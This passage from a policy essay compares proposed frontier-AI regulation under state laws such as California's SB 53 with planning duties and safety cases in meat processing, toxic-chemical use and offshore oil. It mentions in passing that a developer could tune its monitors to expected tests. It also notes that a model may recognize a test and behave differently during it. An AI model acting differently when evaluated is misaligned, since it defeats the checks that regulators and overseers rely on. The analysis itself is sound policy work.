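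The experiments also give mixed support to Schwarcz's prediction that vague duties make people cautious because they fear an official will disagree with them. Agoglia and colleagues found evidence that worry about second-guessing by regulators helped explain their result. Hunter and colleagues did not find this in their study, where concern about the economic substance of the lease mattered more.

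Another experiment, by Peytcheva (2018), may be closer to the problem of judging an AI model. Participants classified a picture as a duck or a rabbit and had a financial reason to choose the rabbit. Broad guidelines reduced the number who chose the rabbit, but only when the picture was ambiguous. Evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities is also often ambiguous, and a developer hurrying to release a model has a short-term incentive to judge it safe. These studies therefore give some support to using broad principles in AI regulation.

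Precise AI rules would invite creative compliance. A developer could stop training just below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If it had to test its monitors on staged misbehavior, it could tune them to the kinds of cases it expected to be tested on. But the finance staff in these experiments were used to auditors questioning their choices, and California requires no audit of a developer's decisions. So the studies cannot show that a principle would restrain people who expect nobody to check.

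### When companies write their own plans

Food, chemical and environmental regulation used duties like SB 53's, which firms write for themselves, before SB 53 did. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) explains when such duties make sense. A regulator can require a particular technology or practice if firms are similar and their methods are stable. It can set a target if it can easily measure the result. If firms differ or change quickly, and the harm is hard to measure, the best option may be to make each firm study its own risks and plan how to control them.

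Frontier AI appears to meet both conditions. It has few developers, but their methods change quickly, and a regulator cannot measure a catastrophe that has not happened. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that the same conditions make it hard for a regulator to recognize a good plan.

Meat and poultry processing shows how hard it can be for regulators to judge a company's own safety plan. Since the late 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has required each plant to identify the hazards at every stage of production, choose the points where it can control them, set its own limit for each point and record whether it stays within that limit. USDA inspectors check plants continuously, but Coglianese and Lazer report that on-site inspectors could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in two large inspection offices said it could take up to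 five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

When the USDA examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The omissions may have been careless, but a company writing such an analysis, like an AI developer writing a safety framework, also has a reason to leave out a danger that would be expensive to fix and that an inspector is unlikely to notice.

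Salmonella nevertheless fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat, after the rule took effect. But there was no comparison group, and the USDA had also set specific limits for Salmonella and *E. coli*. Those limits may have contributed as much to the decline as the plans did.

Massachusetts tried a weaker version for toxic chemicals. Companies that use large amounts must analyze how they use them, write a plan to use less, and have a state-authorized planner certify the plan. They do not have to follow the plan, and the public cannot see it. Massachusetts credited the law with at least part of a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. But emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, including ones without a comparable law.

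Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, ran a better test by comparing plants that faced a planning law with plants that did not, using data on just over 31,000 US manufacturing plants. Plants under planning laws had larger falls in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to practice source reduction, which means creating less pollution in the first place. This is the best evidence from the four cases that a duty to plan can change what companies do, even when the state doesn't prescribe the method.

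The study has limits. States chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have been pressuring polluters in other ways. Companies also report their own releases. A second study of state programs, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports.

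The reason planning works may not carry over to AI. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a company forced to study its waste may find money-saving changes it had never looked for. A factory saves money when its plan leads it to buy less solvent, at least until it has found the inexpensive changes. A developer that delays a model or uses more computing power for monitoring usually loses money, so it has less reason to act on what it learns. SB 53 partly makes up for this because, unlike the Massachusetts law, it requires developers to follow their plans.

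### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's official inquiry recommended replacing Britain's detailed offshore rules with a system that set goals. The case studies in the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) describe how that system works.

Its central requirement is the safety case, which Schuett and colleagues suggested for frontier AI. An offshore safety case is a document, often several hundred pages long, in which the operator of an installation argues that it has found every hazard that could cause a major accident and has suitable measures to control each one. The operator must reduce the risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which is a broad principle. The operator first judges what is practicable, but the regulator,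 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has to be satisfied. Once HSE accepts the case, the operator breaks the law if it doesn't do what it committed to in the document. It must review the case thoroughly every five years, or sooner after a significant change.

Britain kept specific rules alongside broad duties. For example, operators must provide a safe means of evacuation, and HSE's guidance normally calls for enough covered lifeboats for 150% of the people on board. Operators can comply by following the guidance or by justifying another method. This resembles the broad duties and optional detail that OpenAI requested in 2025, but British operators also have to convince a skilled regulator.

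The offshore division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had about 125 people for roughly 320 installations. It reviewed about 100 safety cases a year and charged operators for the time. In 2015, it found more than 750 failures to comply through 135 planned inspections and 92 investigations, but issued only 35 formal enforcement notices. HSE prefers to solve problems with the operator. A critic could call this lenient, and outsiders cannot easily judge because the safety cases are confidential.

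Officials, companies and unions told the National Academies that the change had made major accidents less likely. Norway, which has a similar system, estimated from leaks, fires and other warning signs that its risk of a major accident had halved in about a decade. But there is no comparison with what would have happened under the old rules. Bennear's *Beyond Belts and Suspenders*, from Duke's Nicholas School, describes a hearing at which officials from Britain, Norway and Australia all believed the safety case worked, based mostly on anecdotes and limited data on near misses.

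This is hard to test because major disasters are rare. Suppose the old rules left a 2% chance of a major disaster each year and safety cases halved it to 1%. A country would have a 67% chance of going 20 years without a major disaster under the old rules, and an 82% chance under safety cases. Going 20 years without one would therefore be only slight evidence that safety cases had reduced the risk.

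The United States regulated offshore drilling mainly through detailed technical rules until the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. A national commission then concluded that hundreds of pages of requirements had not kept up with the risks of new drilling methods, which is the kind of failure AI developers warn about. The government added a requirement that each operator write a safety management program.

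At first, operators could audit their own programs. The U.S. regulator found that many operators cared more about having the paperwork than about using it, and that they had adopted standard programs that did not fit their operations. It then required outside audits, but it could not accredit auditors itself, so it gave that job to a center run by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. Britain and the United States both made companies plan for their own risks, but only Britain required a regulator to accept the whole plan, and the British regulator had specialists who could understand it.

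*Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* (Bennear, 2015) finds that Britain, Norway and the United States are converging on a mixture of strict liability, specific rules and planning requirements.

### How frontier AI compares

The table compares two of these systems with the state laws on frontier AI.

| Condition | US meat and poultry | UK offshore oil | Frontier AI under the three state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
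| **Number regulated** | Roughly 5,000 plants | About 320 installations | A handful of developers |
| **What officials can measure** | Bacteria in samples, sometimes only after the meat has shipped | Leaks, fires and injuries | Reported incidents; no agreed measure of catastrophic risk |
| **Who judges the plan** | Inspectors who could mostly check only whether the plant followed it | Specialist engineers at HSE | The developer; in Illinois, an auditor also checks compliance from 2028 |
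| **Power to refuse** | No advance approval | The operator needs an accepted safety case | None |

Advance review is more practical for AI than for most industries because there are few developers. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that the US regulator, unlike Canada's better-funded one, did not approve fish processors' plans in advance because it had too few resources for so many plants. Even with 20 major AI models a year, a regulator would have only a fifth as many safety cases to read as HSE. Frontier AI also meets two conditions that Coglianese and Lazer say make early review more useful: nobody can specify a good plan in advance, and firms have reasons to hide problems.

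Assessing 20 safety cases well would still be difficult. An offshore engineer can calculate how much pressure a valve will withstand, and much of an operator's safety case consists of promises to follow established technical standards. AI developers have few such standards to cite. Officials would often be unable to tell whether a model's risk was as low as reasonably practicable, because nobody would know how much a safeguard reduced it. The decision to refuse a safety case would then depend heavily on the official's judgment, so developers might reasonably want published reasons or a way to appeal.

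Models also change faster than oil platforms. A platform may stand for decades, and its safety case needs a full review only every five years. A developer may replace a model within months, after changing its safeguards several times. The regulator would have to decide which changes need a new case, and whether the first case is due before training, before internal use or before release. Inspections are also less reliable for models, since a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it.

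The older industries also had disasters to learn from. Britain rewrote its offshore regime after Piper Alpha, the United States changed its approach after Deepwater Horizon, and American regulators developed their planning rules for chemical plants after an accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. Each time, investigators could study what had gone wrong and the industry could continue under better rules. Legislators cannot count on learning this way with AI if the first disaster could be far larger than any of these.
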